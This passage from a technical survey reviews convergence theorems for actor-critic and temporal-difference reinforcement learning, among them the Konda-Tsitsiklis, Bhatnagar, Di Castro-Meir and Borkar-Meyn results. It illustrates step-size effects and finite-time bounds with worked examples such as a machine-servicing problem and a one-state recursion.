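Setting φ = ψ meets the span condition but may violate the requirement that, after subtracting the mean of each feature, the weighted mean square of wᵀφ is at least c|w|², with the same c > 0 for all θ. This requirement keeps the critic's equation well conditioned for all θ. In the machine example, the score is p′/p for servicing and −p′/(1 − p) for not servicing, and both shrink to zero as p levels off near 0.05 or 0.95. Rescaling the feature to 1 − p for servicing and −p for not servicing preserves its span and meets the requirement. Konda and Tsitsiklis also allow more features than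 policy parameters, partly to avoid such degenerate cases.

### The critic and actor updates

The algorithm runs along a single trajectory. Suppose the learner moves from the pair (s, u), with reward r, to the pair (s′, u′), with reward r′. It stores an estimate Ĵ of the average reward and an eligibility trace z, and computes

δ = r − Ĵ + wᵀφ(s′, u′) − wᵀφ(s, u),

Ĵ ← Ĵ + a(n)(r′ − Ĵ),

w ← w + a(n)δz,

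z ← λz + φ(s′, u′),

θ ← θ + b(n)Γ(w)[wᵀφ(s′, u′)]ψ(s′, u′).

The last line is the actor, and the others are the critic. The factor Γ(w) is positive and shrinks in proportion to 1/|w| for large w, so large critic weights cannot cause a large policy change. With λ = 1, the trace would keep accumulating, so the TD(1) critic restarts it at φ(s′, u′) whenever the chain visits a fixed state s*.

Both step sequences must be nonincreasing and satisfy the classical conditions, and the sum of (b(n)/a(n))^d must be finite for some d > 0. The last condition is slightly stronger than requiring b(n)/a(n) to tend to zero. A ratio of n^(−1/3) satisfies it with d = 4, but 1/ln n fails for every d.

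The remaining assumptions concern the policies. Each policy must give every action a positive probability and produce an irreducible, aperiodic chain, and the scores must be bounded and have bounded derivatives. There must also be a number N such that, from any state and under any sequence of policies, the chain reaches s* within N steps with at least some fixed positive probability. In the machine example, keeping p between 0.05 and 0.95 ensures this. If p could approach zero, the wait for a day in good condition could become arbitrarily long.

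For infinite state spaces, Konda and Tsitsiklis replace this last condition with a drift condition that holds uniformly over all policies, and call it "one of the most restrictive of our assumptions". They check it for an inventory problem in which the policy orders enough stock to reach a random target level, and θ controls the centre of that level's distribution.

### A lower limit of zero

Konda and Tsitsiklis first prove that the critic's weights stay bounded and that their distance from w̄(θ(n)), the limit they would have if θ were frozen at its current value, tends to zero with probability one. The proof treats the noise as Markovian and needs no projection. It also doesn't require θ(n) to converge or stay bounded, because the assumptions hold uniformly in θ.

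With a TD(1) critic, the limit w̄ᵀφ is the projection of Q, so the actor's average direction is ∇J times the positive factor Γ. With λ below 1, the critic converges to the solution of a projected Bellman equation, which generally differs from the projection of Q. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the resulting error in the gradient is at most C(1 − λ), for a constant C that does not depend on λ.

For the machine with the rescaled feature, the TD(1) critic converges to w̄ = 2, but the TD(λ) critic converges to w̄ = 3λ − 1, because the earnings from a service arrive one day later and the trace gives them a weight of only λ. Apart from Γ, the actor's average direction is therefore (3λ − 1)p′ instead of 2p′. If λ is below 1/3, this direction has the wrong sign, so the actor learns to service the machine as rarely as it can, and the average reward falls towards 0.1 instead of rising towards 1.9.

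Their Theorem 3.4 states that, under the assumptions above:

- with a TD(1) critic, lim inf |∇J(θ(n))| = 0 with probability one;
- for every ε > 0, there is a λ sufficiently close to 1 such that, with a TD(λ) critic, lim inf |∇J(θ(n))| < ε with probability one.

The lower limit of a bounded sequence is the smallest value that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely many times. It appears here because the proof adds up the increases in J. By a Taylor expansion, an actor step with an exact critic raises J by about b(n)Γ|∇J|² on average. If the gradient's norm stayed above some positive level from some iteration on, these increases would sum to infinity, as the b(n) do, which is impossible because J is bounded. The norm must therefore keep returning to values near zero, but this argument does not show that it stays there.

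The theorem does not guarantee that the policy at any particular late iteration is nearly stationary, or that θ(n) or J(θ(n)) converges, because it only establishes a lower limit of zero. A sequence that is 0 at iterations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1 at all others, also has a lower limit of zero. With a TD(1) critic in the machine example, θ(n) drifts to infinity as p approaches 0.95.

A gradient near zero does not imply a good policy either. In the machine example, p′ vanishes at both ends, so the gradient also has a lower limit of zero in a run with λ below 1/3 that drifts towards the worst available policy. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the TD(1) result as convergence to a local optimum, which is more than the theorem states.

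### An actor that uses the temporal difference

In the first algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues, the critic estimates the value of states instead of state-action pairs. Its estimate is f(s)ᵀv, with fixed features f(s), and the same temporal difference δ drives both updates:

δ = r − Ĵ + f(s′)ᵀv − f(s)ᵀv,

v ← v + a(n)δf(s),

θ ← Π(θ + b(n)δψ(s, u)).

Here r is the reward just received, and Π projects θ onto a fixed bounded region.

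If the critic's estimates were exact, the mean of δ given s and u would be the advantage of the action, Q(s, u) − V(s). Subtracting V(s) may reduce the variance and does not change the gradient, for the same reason that state-only features contribute nothing to it. The critic's features no longer have to contain the scores or change with θ. But if the features cannot represent V, the actor's direction is biased.

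To describe the bias, hold θ fixed and let v have its TD limit. Let q(s) be the expected reward in state s, minus J, plus the expected estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for s. This is the amount by which the Bellman equation fails in s. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that the actor's average direction is ∇J(θ) + e(θ), with

e(θ) = Σ d(s)∇q(s).

They also show that Σ d(s)q(s) = 0 for every θ, so e(θ) = −Σ q(s)∇d(s) by the product rule. The bias is therefore zero if the critic satisfies the Bellman equation in every state, or if the policy does not affect how often each state occurs.

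In the machine example, a feature that equals 1 in good condition and 0 in poor condition represents V up to a constant, so there is no bias. Suppose instead that the only feature is +1 or −1, set by a daily coin toss independent of the machine. The TD limit is then v = 0, so δ includes the cost of today's service but not the earnings it brings tomorrow. The actor's average direction becomes −p′ instead of 2p′, and the actor moves towards the least servicing that the projection allows.

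The actor follows the ODE

dθ/dt = Π̂[∇J(θ) + e(θ)],

where Π̂ accounts for the projection at the boundary. The theorem compares this with the unbiased equation dθ/dt = Π̂[∇J(θ)], whose stable equilibria are the local maxima of J within the region. For every ε > 0 there is a κ > 0 such that, if |e(θ)| < κ for all θ, then θ(n) converges to the ε-neighbourhood of these maxima with probability one.

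This conclusion applies to every late iterate, whereas Konda and Tsitsiklis bound only a limit inferior. But it depends on a bias that the user usually cannot measure, and the theorem gives no formula for κ. The analysis covers only λ = 0, so moving λ towards 1 is not an option here.

An earlier draft, *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), claimed convergence to a local maximum of the average reward plus a measure of the temporal difference error. The 2009 statement is safer because, with several policy parameters, e(θ) need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single quantity that the biased actor increases.

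Bhatnagar and colleagues needed the projection because they could not show that the actor stays bounded. They found no Lyapunov function, and they could not establish the limit h_∞ that the Borkar-Meyn theorem requires, because the stationary distribution and the critic's limit both depend on θ in complicated ways. They acknowledge that the iterates may in principle get trapped at an unstable equilibrium, and cite Pemantle's theorem for the case where the noise acts in all directions. They also treat the noise as martingale differences, although it is Markovian on a single trajectory.

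### Natural gradients

The other three algorithms use the natural gradient, F(θ)⁻¹∇J(θ), where F(θ) = E[ψψᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix of the policy, so that the change in policy doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. For the machine, following the ordinary gradient changes p at a rate of 2(p′)², which depends on how p varies with θ, while following the natural gradient changes p at a rate of 2p(1 − p), whatever the relation between p and θ.

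The second algorithm estimates F⁻¹ directly from the observed scores. The third avoids storing a matrix and learns a second weight vector on the fast clock:

w ← w + a(n)[δψ − ψψᵀw].

For fixed θ, w tends to F⁻¹E[δψ], which is the natural gradient with the same source of bias as before, so the actor can move θ along w. The fourth algorithm combines the two approaches. Since F⁻¹ is positive definite, multiplying by it doesn't change where the gradient is zero, and the neighbourhood theorem holds for all four algorithms. For the second and fourth, the theorem also requires the estimates of F and of its inverse to stay bounded.

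Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the algorithms on randomly generated decision processes, one with 30 states, 4 actions and 8 state features, and another with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 features. The critic's step sizes shrank like n^(−2/3) and the actor's like 1/n. The average rewards below are means over 100 runs on the smaller problem and 20 on the larger.

| | 30 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
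| Ordinary gradient | 1.592 | 0.764 |
| Natural gradient, estimated F⁻¹ | 1.582 | 0.872 |
| Natural gradient, learned w | 1.597 | 0.918 |
| Natural gradient, both | 1.570 | 0.871 |
| Algorithm of Konda and Tsitsiklis | 0.607 | 0.144 |
| Best possible without feature limits | 1.618 | 1.170 |

The runs lasted about one million steps on the smaller problem and four million on the larger. Bhatnagar and colleagues used no projection, but the iterates stayed bounded. They selected the step-size constants that performed best on these two problems and warn that the experiments were too limited to compare rates of convergence. The algorithm of Konda and Tsitsiklis came last by a wide margin, although its guarantee with a TD(1) critic involves no bias. That guarantee is asymptotic, and the algorithm may still have been far from its limit after four million steps.

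On the larger problem, the best algorithm reached only 78 per cent of the optimum. Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute this to the limited features, but a local maximum or a run stopped before convergence could produce the same figures.

### Actor and critic at similar speeds

Di Castro and Meir (2010), in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, dropped the requirement that the actor's steps become negligible relative to the critic's, partly because they found it hard to justify two very different time scales within one anatomical structure of the brain. The actor uses steps a(n), the critic's weights use c₁a(n), and the average-reward estimate uses c₂a(n), with fixed constants c₁ and c₂. As in the algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues, the actor moves along δψ. The critic may use an eligibility trace with any λ below 1, and clipping keeps each of its weights within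 fixed bounds.

With a single clock, the limiting ODE contains all three variables:

dθ/dt = ∇J(θ) + E(θ, w, Ĵ),

dw/dt = c₁[A(θ)w + b(θ) + k(θ)(J(θ) − Ĵ)],

dĴ/dt = c₂[J(θ) − Ĵ].

E is the gradient error caused by the difference between the critic's current estimates and the true values. A, b and k come from averaging the TD(λ) update, and the clipping modifies the second equation at the bounds. The critic now lags behind its target for as long as the target moves. For example, if J(θ) rises at a constant rate v, Ĵ eventually trails it by v/c₂.

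Di Castro and Meir prove that the algorithm converges to an invariant set of this ODE with probability one, and that the solutions of the ODE satisfy

lim inf |∇J(θ(t))| ≤ B₁/c₁ + B₂/c₂ + B₃ε,

where ε is the largest error, over all policies, of the best approximation to the value function that the features allow. The constants B₁, B₂ and B₃ depend on the decision process and the policies.

The proof again relies on J being bounded. Where the gradient is larger than the error E, J still rises along the solution, so the solution cannot stay there forever. The linear example with f = 3y − x and g = 2y − x had no such bounded quantity, and the lag led to divergence.

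Increasing c₁ and c₂ reduces the first two terms but makes the critic noisier, and the third term remains for any fixed set of features. Di Castro and Meir describe their bounds as too loose for practical use. The theorem of Bhatnagar and colleagues also guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood when the critic is biased, although Di Castro and Meir present this as a drawback of using a single time scale and describe the two-timescale algorithms as converging to an optimum. Using a single time scale adds the two lag terms and gives a result for a lower limit instead of a limit.

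In simulations on three kinds of randomly generated problems, the single-timescale algorithm initially improved faster than the ordinary-gradient algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues on all three. It ended with a higher average reward on two and a lower one on the third. Di Castro and Meir suggest starting with one timescale and switching smoothly to two, but leave the analysis to future work.

### Boundedness without projection

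Borkar's 1997 theorem assumes bounded iterates, and Bhatnagar and colleagues had to use a projection. Mahadevan and colleagues, whose boundedness result was discussed earlier, need neither. They model the noise as a Markov chain W(n), and their update functions H(x, y, W) and G(x, y, W) replace both f and g and the associated noise terms.

Earlier proofs for two timescales typically bounded the fast variable by the current value of the slow one. Mahadevan and colleagues could not establish this under their weaker noise conditions. They prove instead that, with probability one,

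|x(n)| ≤ K(1 + max |y(i)|),

where the maximum runs over all i ≤ n and the finite constant K may differ from run to run.

The proof divides the fast clock into blocks and rescales both variables by the largest norm of the pair (x, y) at the start of any block so far. Within a late block, the rescaled y hardly moves, and the rescaled x approaches an equilibrium whose size is at most a constant times |y|. So if x is much larger than y at the start of a block, the norm of the pair is no larger at the start of the next. Within a block, the norm can grow only by a bounded factor, so x can never far exceed the largest y so far. Since the scaling factor never decreases, the tracking error vanishes along all blocks, not only along a subsequence.

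The rest of the proof uses the slow timescale, on which the rescaled y follows an ODE with x at its equilibrium. The origin of this ODE is stable, so the iterates cannot grow without bound, as in the Borkar-Meyn theorem. Given this boundedness, the two-timescale argument shows that the iterates converge to (μ(y*), y*).

Mahadevan and colleagues also point out an error in a 2025 paper by Chandak, Haque and Bambos, who claimed almost sure convergence for similar recursions. Their proof bounded the mean squares and inferred that almost every run is bounded. The inference fails if, for example, x(n) equals √n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently at each n. The mean square is always 1, but almost every run is unbounded.

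Their introduction names actor-critic methods as a main example of two-timescale recursions, but the theorem does not cover an actor that learns from its own policy's data. The theorem assumes a single chain with one stationary distribution and transition probabilities that do not depend on the iterates. The machine example violates this assumption because the actor changes p, the probability that the machine is in good condition tomorrow.

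An actor that learns from the data of a fixed policy would avoid this problem, but the slow ODE must still have a unique globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, and J may have several local maxima. The rescaled slow ODE must also have a stable origin. For the machine, the gradient and the critic's limit are both bounded, so rescaling reduces the actor's equation to dθ/dt = 0, whose solutions stay where they start instead of converging to the origin. A penalty that pulls θ towards zero could make the origin stable, but it would change the objective and might still leave several maxima. Mahadevan and colleagues leave actor-critic methods to future work.

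### Proved and unproved

The theorems establish the following, each with probability one and under its own assumptions.

| | Actor's steps relative to the critic's | What keeps the iterates in check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konda and Tsitsiklis, TD(1) | Ratio tends to zero | Proof for the critic, none needed for θ | The lower limit of the gradient norm is zero |
| Konda and Tsitsiklis, TD(λ) | Ratio tends to zero | The same | The lower limit is below ε if λ is close enough to 1 |
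| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Ratio tends to zero | Projection of θ | θ(n) approaches a neighbourhood of the local maxima if the bias is small for every policy |
| Di Castro and Meir | Constant ratio | Clipping of the critic's weights | The lower limit is at most a bound set by the critic's lag and its features |
| Mahadevan and colleagues | Ratio tends to zero | Proof for both variables | Convergence to a unique equilibrium, but not for an on-policy actor |

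Three questions remain open under all of them:

- None of the theorems shows that the actor finds the best policy. Suppose the machine is in good condition only after service on two consecutive days. Then J = 3p² − p, and the gradient is negative for p below 1/6. An actor that starts there and follows the exact gradient ends near p = 0.05, with an average reward of about −0.04, although p = 0.95 would give 1.76.
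- None of them covers a neural-network critic. A linear critic has one equilibrium for each policy, which the two-timescale argument needs, whereas a nonlinear one can diverge even when the policy is fixed. The policy itself may be nonlinear if its scores meet the stated bounds. But the span condition of Konda and Tsitsiklis then requires about as many critic features as the policy has parameters, unless the scores are linearly dependent.
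- None of them bounds the number of iterations. Bhatnagar and colleagues list the rate of convergence among the open problems, and bounds for actor-critic methods with linear features appeared only a decade later.

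## Why the convergence proof gives no iteration count

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) names two questions that the asymptotic theorems do not answer: how many samples the algorithm needs, and how to choose the learning rates of the actor and the critic. Both questions arise even for a single recursion with one equilibrium. The tracking proof relies on constants and starting indices that exist, but it does not give their sizes. It also measures progress in algorithmic time, and one unit of that time can take an enormous number of iterations. An example without noise isolates this last effect.

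### One state, no noise

Consider a decision process with a single state, to which every step returns with the same reward r. Its value is r/(1 − γ). With one weight w and the constant feature 1, TD(0) becomes

w(n+1) = w(n) + a(n)[r + γw(n) − w(n)].

Subtracting r/(1 − γ) from both sides gives a recursion for the error:

e(n+1) = [1 − (1 − γ)a(n)]e(n).

The ODE is de/dt = −(1 − γ)e, so after t units of algorithmic time the error is exp(−(1 − γ)t) times its initial value. A tenfold reduction takes ln 10/(1 − γ) units, which is about 23 at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

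With a(n) = 1/(n+1), the fraction of the error left after N iterations is the product of 1 − (1 − γ)/k for k from 1 to N. For large N this is close to N^(−(1−γ))/Γ(γ), where Γ is the gamma function, Γ(0.9) ≈ 1.069 and Γ(0.99) ≈ 1.006. Setting the fraction equal to 1/10 gives

N ≈ (10/Γ(γ))^(1/(1−γ)),

which is 5.1 billion at γ = 0.9 and 5.6 × 10⁹⁹ at γ = 0.99. The ODE alone predicts almost the same. Algorithmic time is about ln N + 0.58 for these steps, and it reaches 23 when N is about 5.6 billion.

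With a(n) = (n+1)^(−0.6), algorithmic time after N iterations is about 2.5N^0.4 − 1.95, which reaches 23 after about 316 iterations. Multiplying out the actual factors gives 309 iterations.

| Step size a(n) | Iterations for a tenfold reduction, γ = 0.9 | The same, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n+1) | 5.1 billion | 5.6 × 10⁹⁹ |
| (n+1)^(−0.6) | 309 | about 83,000 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)(n+1)) | 90 | 900 |

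The step sizes in the last row come from *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019), which uses them for Q-learning. They make the product telescope to exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)N).

All three sequences satisfy the two classical conditions, so the theorem of Borkar and Meyn gives the same guarantee for each. The theorem also allows much slower sequences. Borkar and Meyn list 1/(1 + n log(n+1)) as a suitable choice for the asynchronous version of their algorithm, in which different processors update different components. Algorithmic time then grows like ln ln n, and the number of iterations needed for the tenfold reduction at γ = 0.9 has several hundred million digits.

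Steps of 1/(n+1) also do worse than larger steps when the example includes noise, which shrinking steps are meant to suppress. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward has variance 1. After a million iterations with steps of 1/(n+1), the noise contributes a standard deviation of about 0.35 to the estimate, because noise from the first few steps decays as slowly as the starting error. The standard deviation is about 0.036 with steps of (n+1)^(−0.6), and 0.01 with the rescaled steps, which give every noise term the same weight, 1/(1 + 0.1N).

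Choosing the rescaled steps requires knowing the contraction rate, which is 1 − γ here. With linear features, the rate depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix A, which depend on transition probabilities the user does not know.

### Constants that depend on the run

The convergence proof of Borkar and Meyn uses a block length T long enough for every ODE solution starting in the run's bounded region to come within δ/2 of the equilibrium, so T depends on the run. In the one-state example with noisy rewards, T = ln(2R/δ)/(1 − γ) for a run that stays within R of the true value. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, T is 53 for R = 10 and 99 for R = 1,000. If the noise is Gaussian, no single R bounds every run, so T is random.

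A value of R that holds with probability 95 per cent would be enough for a high-probability bound, but the boundedness theorem does not provide one. The theorem guarantees that large iterates shrink from some block j₀ onward, but j₀ depends on the run, so the largest iterate has no bound known in advance.

The index j₀ comes from the martingale convergence theorem, which guarantees that the total weighted noise S(n) settles down, but not when. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, note that martingale convergence has no computable rate in general, so a more careful proof of the same theorem could not provide one. They prove a weaker statement with an explicit bound N. Suppose a martingale X(n) has E|X(n)| < K for all n, and let g be any function that sets how long a calm stretch should last. Then there is an n ≤ N such that, with probability above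 1 − λ, the martingale moves by less than ε between n and n + g(n). Applying the map n → n + g(n) about c(K/λε)² times, starting from 0, gives N, where c is an explicit constant.

N can be very large. If g(n) = n + 1, K = 1, c = 1 and λ = ε = 0.1, the map roughly doubles n each time, and N has over 3,000 digits. The theorem also guarantees only one calm stretch, a property logicians call metastability, and the martingale may move again afterward.

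Noise in stochastic approximation often has more structure than a general martingale. If its variance never exceeds σ², Kolmogorov's inequality gives

P(S(n) ever differs from S(m) by ε or more, for n ≥ m) ≤ (σ²/ε²) Σ a(k)²,

where the sum runs over k ≥ m. With steps of 1/(n+1), the right-hand side is at most σ²/(mε²). For σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it falls to 5 per cent at m = 2,000. In the one-state example this repairs the proof, because the reward noise does not depend on the weight. With several states, the noise of TD(0) grows with the weights, and the inequality then needs the bound on the iterates that the proof lacks.

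Researchers in the same field of logic have also studied the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, which underlies many Lyapunov proofs. *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (2024) gives a metastable version and uses it to bound the number of iterations until an abstract stochastic algorithm finds an approximate solution. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) obtains explicit rates, in mean and with probability one, for a class of processes that tend to zero, without using the martingale convergence theorem. Its conditions are stronger than those of the original theorem, but they cover several standard uses in stochastic approximation.

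### Compactness, Gronwall's inequality and slow equations

Some constants in the proof are the same for every run but still have no formula. Borkar and Meyn need a threshold R such that the rescaled field h_r is close to its limit h_∞ whenever the scaling factor r exceeds R. They obtain R from Ascoli's theorem, a compactness result that turns convergence at each point into uniform convergence on bounded sets. For a specific h, one can often calculate R directly. In the one-state example, h_r differs from h_∞ by r̄/r, where r̄ is the mean reward, so no compactness argument is needed.

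Liu and colleagues rely more heavily on compactness in their boundedness proof for Markovian noise. The convergent subsequence of rescaled paths depends on the run, and the proof gives no bound on how far along it one has to go. The law of large numbers they assume gives no rate of convergence either. The law of the iterated logarithm does give one, but its constant also depends on the run.

Gronwall's inequality gives an explicit constant, e^(L(T+1)), by which the noise in a block may be multiplied. The constant is small in the one-state example, where L = 1 − γ and a tenfold reduction requires (1 − γ)T = ln 10. At γ = 0.9 it is about 11. But it can become very large when different directions contract at different speeds. For example, if h(x) = (−0.01x₁, −x₂), the slow component needs T = 230 for a tenfold reduction and the fast one makes L = 1, so the constant is about 10¹⁰⁰. With unit-variance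 noise and steps of 1/(n+1), the block would have to start after about 10²⁰⁰ iterations to offset this constant.

The actual gap is much smaller. Because both components contract, the gap that noise opens in each is at most twice the largest accumulated sum of that noise. Gronwall's inequality does not account for this contraction because it uses only the size of the difference between two slopes. It therefore gives the same bound for h(x) = −x, where gaps shrink, as for h(x) = x, where they grow exponentially.

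Asymptotic stability of the ODE does not determine the speed of convergence either. *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) considers minimising f(x) = x⁴ without noise. The ODE dx/dt = −4x³ has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium at zero, but its solutions approach it only like 1/√t. With steps of 1/n, algorithmic time grows like ln n, so the iterates decrease no faster than about 1/√(ln n). The paper's lower bound implies that a tenfold reduction from x = 1/6 takes more than 10⁴⁷ iterations. With steps of n^(−0.6), the same reduction takes about 430,000 iterations.

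### Early results on step sizes

The dependence on step sizes was known in reinforcement learning before the Borkar-Meyn theorem appeared. Szepesvari (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, studied Q-learning with a table of estimates. Each update concerns one state-action pair, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and its step size is the inverse of the number of visits to that pair. If R is the probability of the rarest pair divided by that of the commonest, then for γ > 1/2 and R(1 − γ) < 1/2, the error after t updates is at most of order

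t^(−R(1−γ))

with probability one. At γ = 0.9 and with equal sampling, this is t^(−0.1), the same exponent as in the one-state example. If the rarest pair occurs half as often as the commonest, the guaranteed exponent falls to 0.05, and each further tenfold reduction then multiplies the number of updates by 10²⁰.

The constant in front remained unspecified. Szepesvari noted that it depends heavily on the sampling, the transition probabilities and the rewards, and expected that the theory of large deviations could turn the result into a bound for finite t. For general step sizes, he proposed replacing t with an "artificial time", the inverse of the product of all factors 1 − a(k), which is roughly the exponential of algorithmic time. He also pointed out that estimating the transition probabilities and rewards by simple averages, then computing the values from them, gives an error of order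 √((log log t)/t) for any discount factor. The slow rate therefore comes from the algorithm and its step sizes, and a better rate is possible with the same data.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that the contrast between the step-size rules holds for finite t. With steps of 1/t^ω, where ω is strictly between 1/2 and 1, the convergence time is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). With steps of 1/t it is exponential, and they gave a simple example in which this exponential dependence occurs. The formula for N above is also exponential in 1/(1 − γ), roughly 10^(1/(1−γ)).

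The rescaled steps remove this dependence while keeping the 1/n decay. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* gives a bound for Q-learning in which the term for the starting error is the product from the one-state example, and the other terms come from the noise. For one hard problem, the theory predicts that reducing the largest component of the error to ε takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) iterations, and simulations show the same scaling. The best possible method needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), so at γ = 0.99 Q-learning still needs about 100 times as many iterations, ignoring constants.

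The same sensitivity appears in optimisation, where the function's curvature corresponds to 1 − γ. Nemirovski and colleagues minimise x²/10 without noise, starting at x = 1. The curvature is 0.2, but a user who overestimates it as 1 would choose steps of 1/n. After a billion iterations, the error is still about 0.0136 (they report more than 0.015, which is slightly too high). Steps of 5/n reach the minimum in one iteration.

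Choosing a large step-size constant C to be safe can be worse than choosing a small one. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Bach and Moulines, 2011) derives an explicit mean-square error bound for steps of C/n^α on functions whose curvature is at least μ. For α = 1, a small C gives a rate of only n^(−μC/2), while a large C multiplies the starting error in the bound by exp(2L²C²), where L limits how fast the noisy gradients can change.

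Both problems can occur at once. Let h(x) = (−10x₁, −0.1x₂). With steps of 1/(n+1), x₁ first grows 126-fold, as in an earlier example, and x₂ needs 5.1 billion iterations to shrink tenfold. With steps of 10/(n+1), x₂ reaches zero after one iteration, but x₁ grows by a factor of 5 × 10²⁸ before it reaches zero at the hundredth iteration. Steps of 10/(n+100) bring x₁ to zero in one iteration and x₂ to a tenth of its initial value in 891, but choosing them requires knowing both rates.

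Bach and Moulines recommend letting the step size decay more slowly, with α between 1/2 and 1, and averaging the iterates. The leading term of the mean-square error is then of order 1/n and does not depend on C. However, the average retains the early iterates, and their contribution to the mean-square error decreases only as 1/n².

Their bound has explicit constants, but it can be very loose. The one-state recursion is gradient descent on (1 − γ)e²/2, so their theorem applies with μ = L = 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, with steps of n^(−0.6) and no noise, the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in the error after about 710,000 iterations, but the recursion takes only 309. Still, a user can calculate the 710,000 before starting, whereas the ODE theorem gives no iteration count.

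### Constant steps and unspecified constants

Borkar and Meyn came close to a finite-time bound themselves. Besides shrinking steps, they studied steps that stay between two positive constants, the larger of which, a, must be below some threshold a*. The iterates then keep fluctuating, and their Theorem 2.3 limits the long-run error. If the ODE has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium, then for every ε > 0 there is a constant b₁ such that

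lim sup P(e(n) ≥ ε) ≤ b₁a.

If the equilibrium is also globally exponentially stable, which means that solutions approach it at least as fast as some e^(−ct), there is a constant b₂ such that lim sup E[e(n)²] ≤ b₂a. Halving the largest step halves this bound on the long-run mean squared error. However, the theorem gives no formula for b₁, b₂ or a*, and it concerns only the limit as n grows.

Theorem 2.4 covers every n. With a constant step a, independent noise and an exponentially stable ODE,

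E[e(n)²] ≤ B₁(a) + B₂(|x(0)|² + 1)exp(−ε₀(a)n).

This bound has the same form as Srikant and Ying's, with one term that persists and one that decays exponentially. But Borkar and Meyn prove only that B₁, B₂ and ε₀ exist, that B₂ does not depend on a, and that B₁ and ε₀ tend to zero with a. Their result rules out, for example, a mean-square error that decays to its long-run level only like 1/n, but a user cannot use it to determine whether a thousand iterations are enough.

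The proof no longer tracks explicit constants once it moves from the recursion to Markov chain theory. With a constant step and independent noise, the iterates form a Markov chain, and a general theorem shows that the chain approaches its stationary distribution at a geometric rate. The theorem requires that the distributions of the chain from different starting points in a bounded set overlap after some time. Borkar and Meyn derive this overlap from the implicit function theorem, assuming that the noise can push the iterate in every direction near the equilibrium. Their argument shows that the overlap is positive but not how large it is, and it may shrink as a does. They cite a formula for the rate in terms of the overlap but do not evaluate it.

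For a linear recursion none of this is necessary. Their example is

x(n+1) = x(n) + a[−(x(n) − x*) + W(n+1)],

where the W(n) are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Squaring the error and taking expectations removes the cross term, so

E[e(n+1)²] = (1 − a)²E[e(n)²] + a²σ².

Iterating this gives

E[e(n)²] ≤ aσ²/(2 − a) + exp(−2an)E[e(0)²].

With σ = 1, e(0) = 10 and a = 0.1, the persistent term is 0.053, and the effect of the initial value falls below it after 38 iterations. With a = 0.01, the persistent term is about ten times smaller, but the effect of the initial value takes 495 iterations to fall below it. Borkar and Meyn conclude that a should be neither too small nor too large.

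The one-state example with reward noise works the same way, except that the contraction per step is (1 − γ)a:

E[e(n)²] ≤ aσ²/((1 − γ)(2 − (1 − γ)a)) + exp(−2(1 − γ)an)E[e(0)²].

At γ = 0.99, keeping the persistent term at 0.05 requires a step size of about 0.001, and the effect of the starting point then takes about 380,000 iterations to fall to the same level. That is 10,000 times as many as the 38 iterations in the example without discounting. The bound in Theorem 2.4 has the same form for both problems, so this difference appears only in the values of B₁ and ε₀.

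### Questions that the ODE answers

A finite-time bound limits the distance to a point, so deriving one requires identifying that point first. Wu and colleagues, for example, measure the critic's error from the weights that solve Aw + b = 0, which is the equilibrium of the critic's ODE for a fixed policy. In the one-state example, the ODE shows that w tends to r/(1 − γ) under every step-size sequence satisfying the classical conditions, including the ones that take 10⁹⁹ iterations.

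The ODE can also show that an algorithm diverges, as in the two-state off-policy example. An upper bound on the error cannot establish divergence, and neither can a failure to derive one, because the proof technique may be too weak.

An asymptotic convergence theorem can hold even when the mean-square error does not tend to zero. In the queue example of Borkar and colleagues, the iterates converge to zero with probability one while E[x(n)²] tends to infinity. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also covers eligibility traces with infinite variance. When the ODE has several equilibria or cycles, the limit set theorem still applies to bounded iterates, even though there may be no single point from which to measure an error.

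The ODE method's assumptions are stronger in one respect, since it requires square-summable steps. Bach and Moulines prove mean-square convergence without this requirement, for steps of C/n^α with any 0 < α ≤ 1, although convergence with probability one can fail when α is below 1/2. The requirements differ because the expected squared error at iteration n depends on the current noise level, while convergence on a single run requires large excursions to stop eventually.

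For linear recursions, the matrix that determines convergence also gives a first estimate of the number of iterations needed. One computes the algorithmic time that the error needs to decay in the direction of the eigenvalue whose real part is closest to zero, then counts how many step sizes add up to that time. In the one-state example, this estimate was 5.6 billion iterations, and the exact number was 5.1 billion. The estimate leaves out noise and any temporary growth of the error, both of which a proved bound must control.

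## Finite-time bounds for temporal difference learning, 2018 onward

To derive a finite-time bound for TD(0), one bounds how the squared distance to the limit w* changes at each update. If every constant in this one-step inequality is explicit, so are the constants in the bound after n steps. Bhandari and colleagues derived such bounds in 2018, first for independent transitions drawn from the stationary distribution and then for a single trajectory.

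### One update of the squared error

Let H(n) = δ(n)φ(s(n)) be the update direction and e(n) the distance |w(n) − w*|. Expanding the square gives

e(n+1)² = e(n)² + 2a(n)(w(n) − w*)ᵀH(n) + a(n)²|H(n)|².

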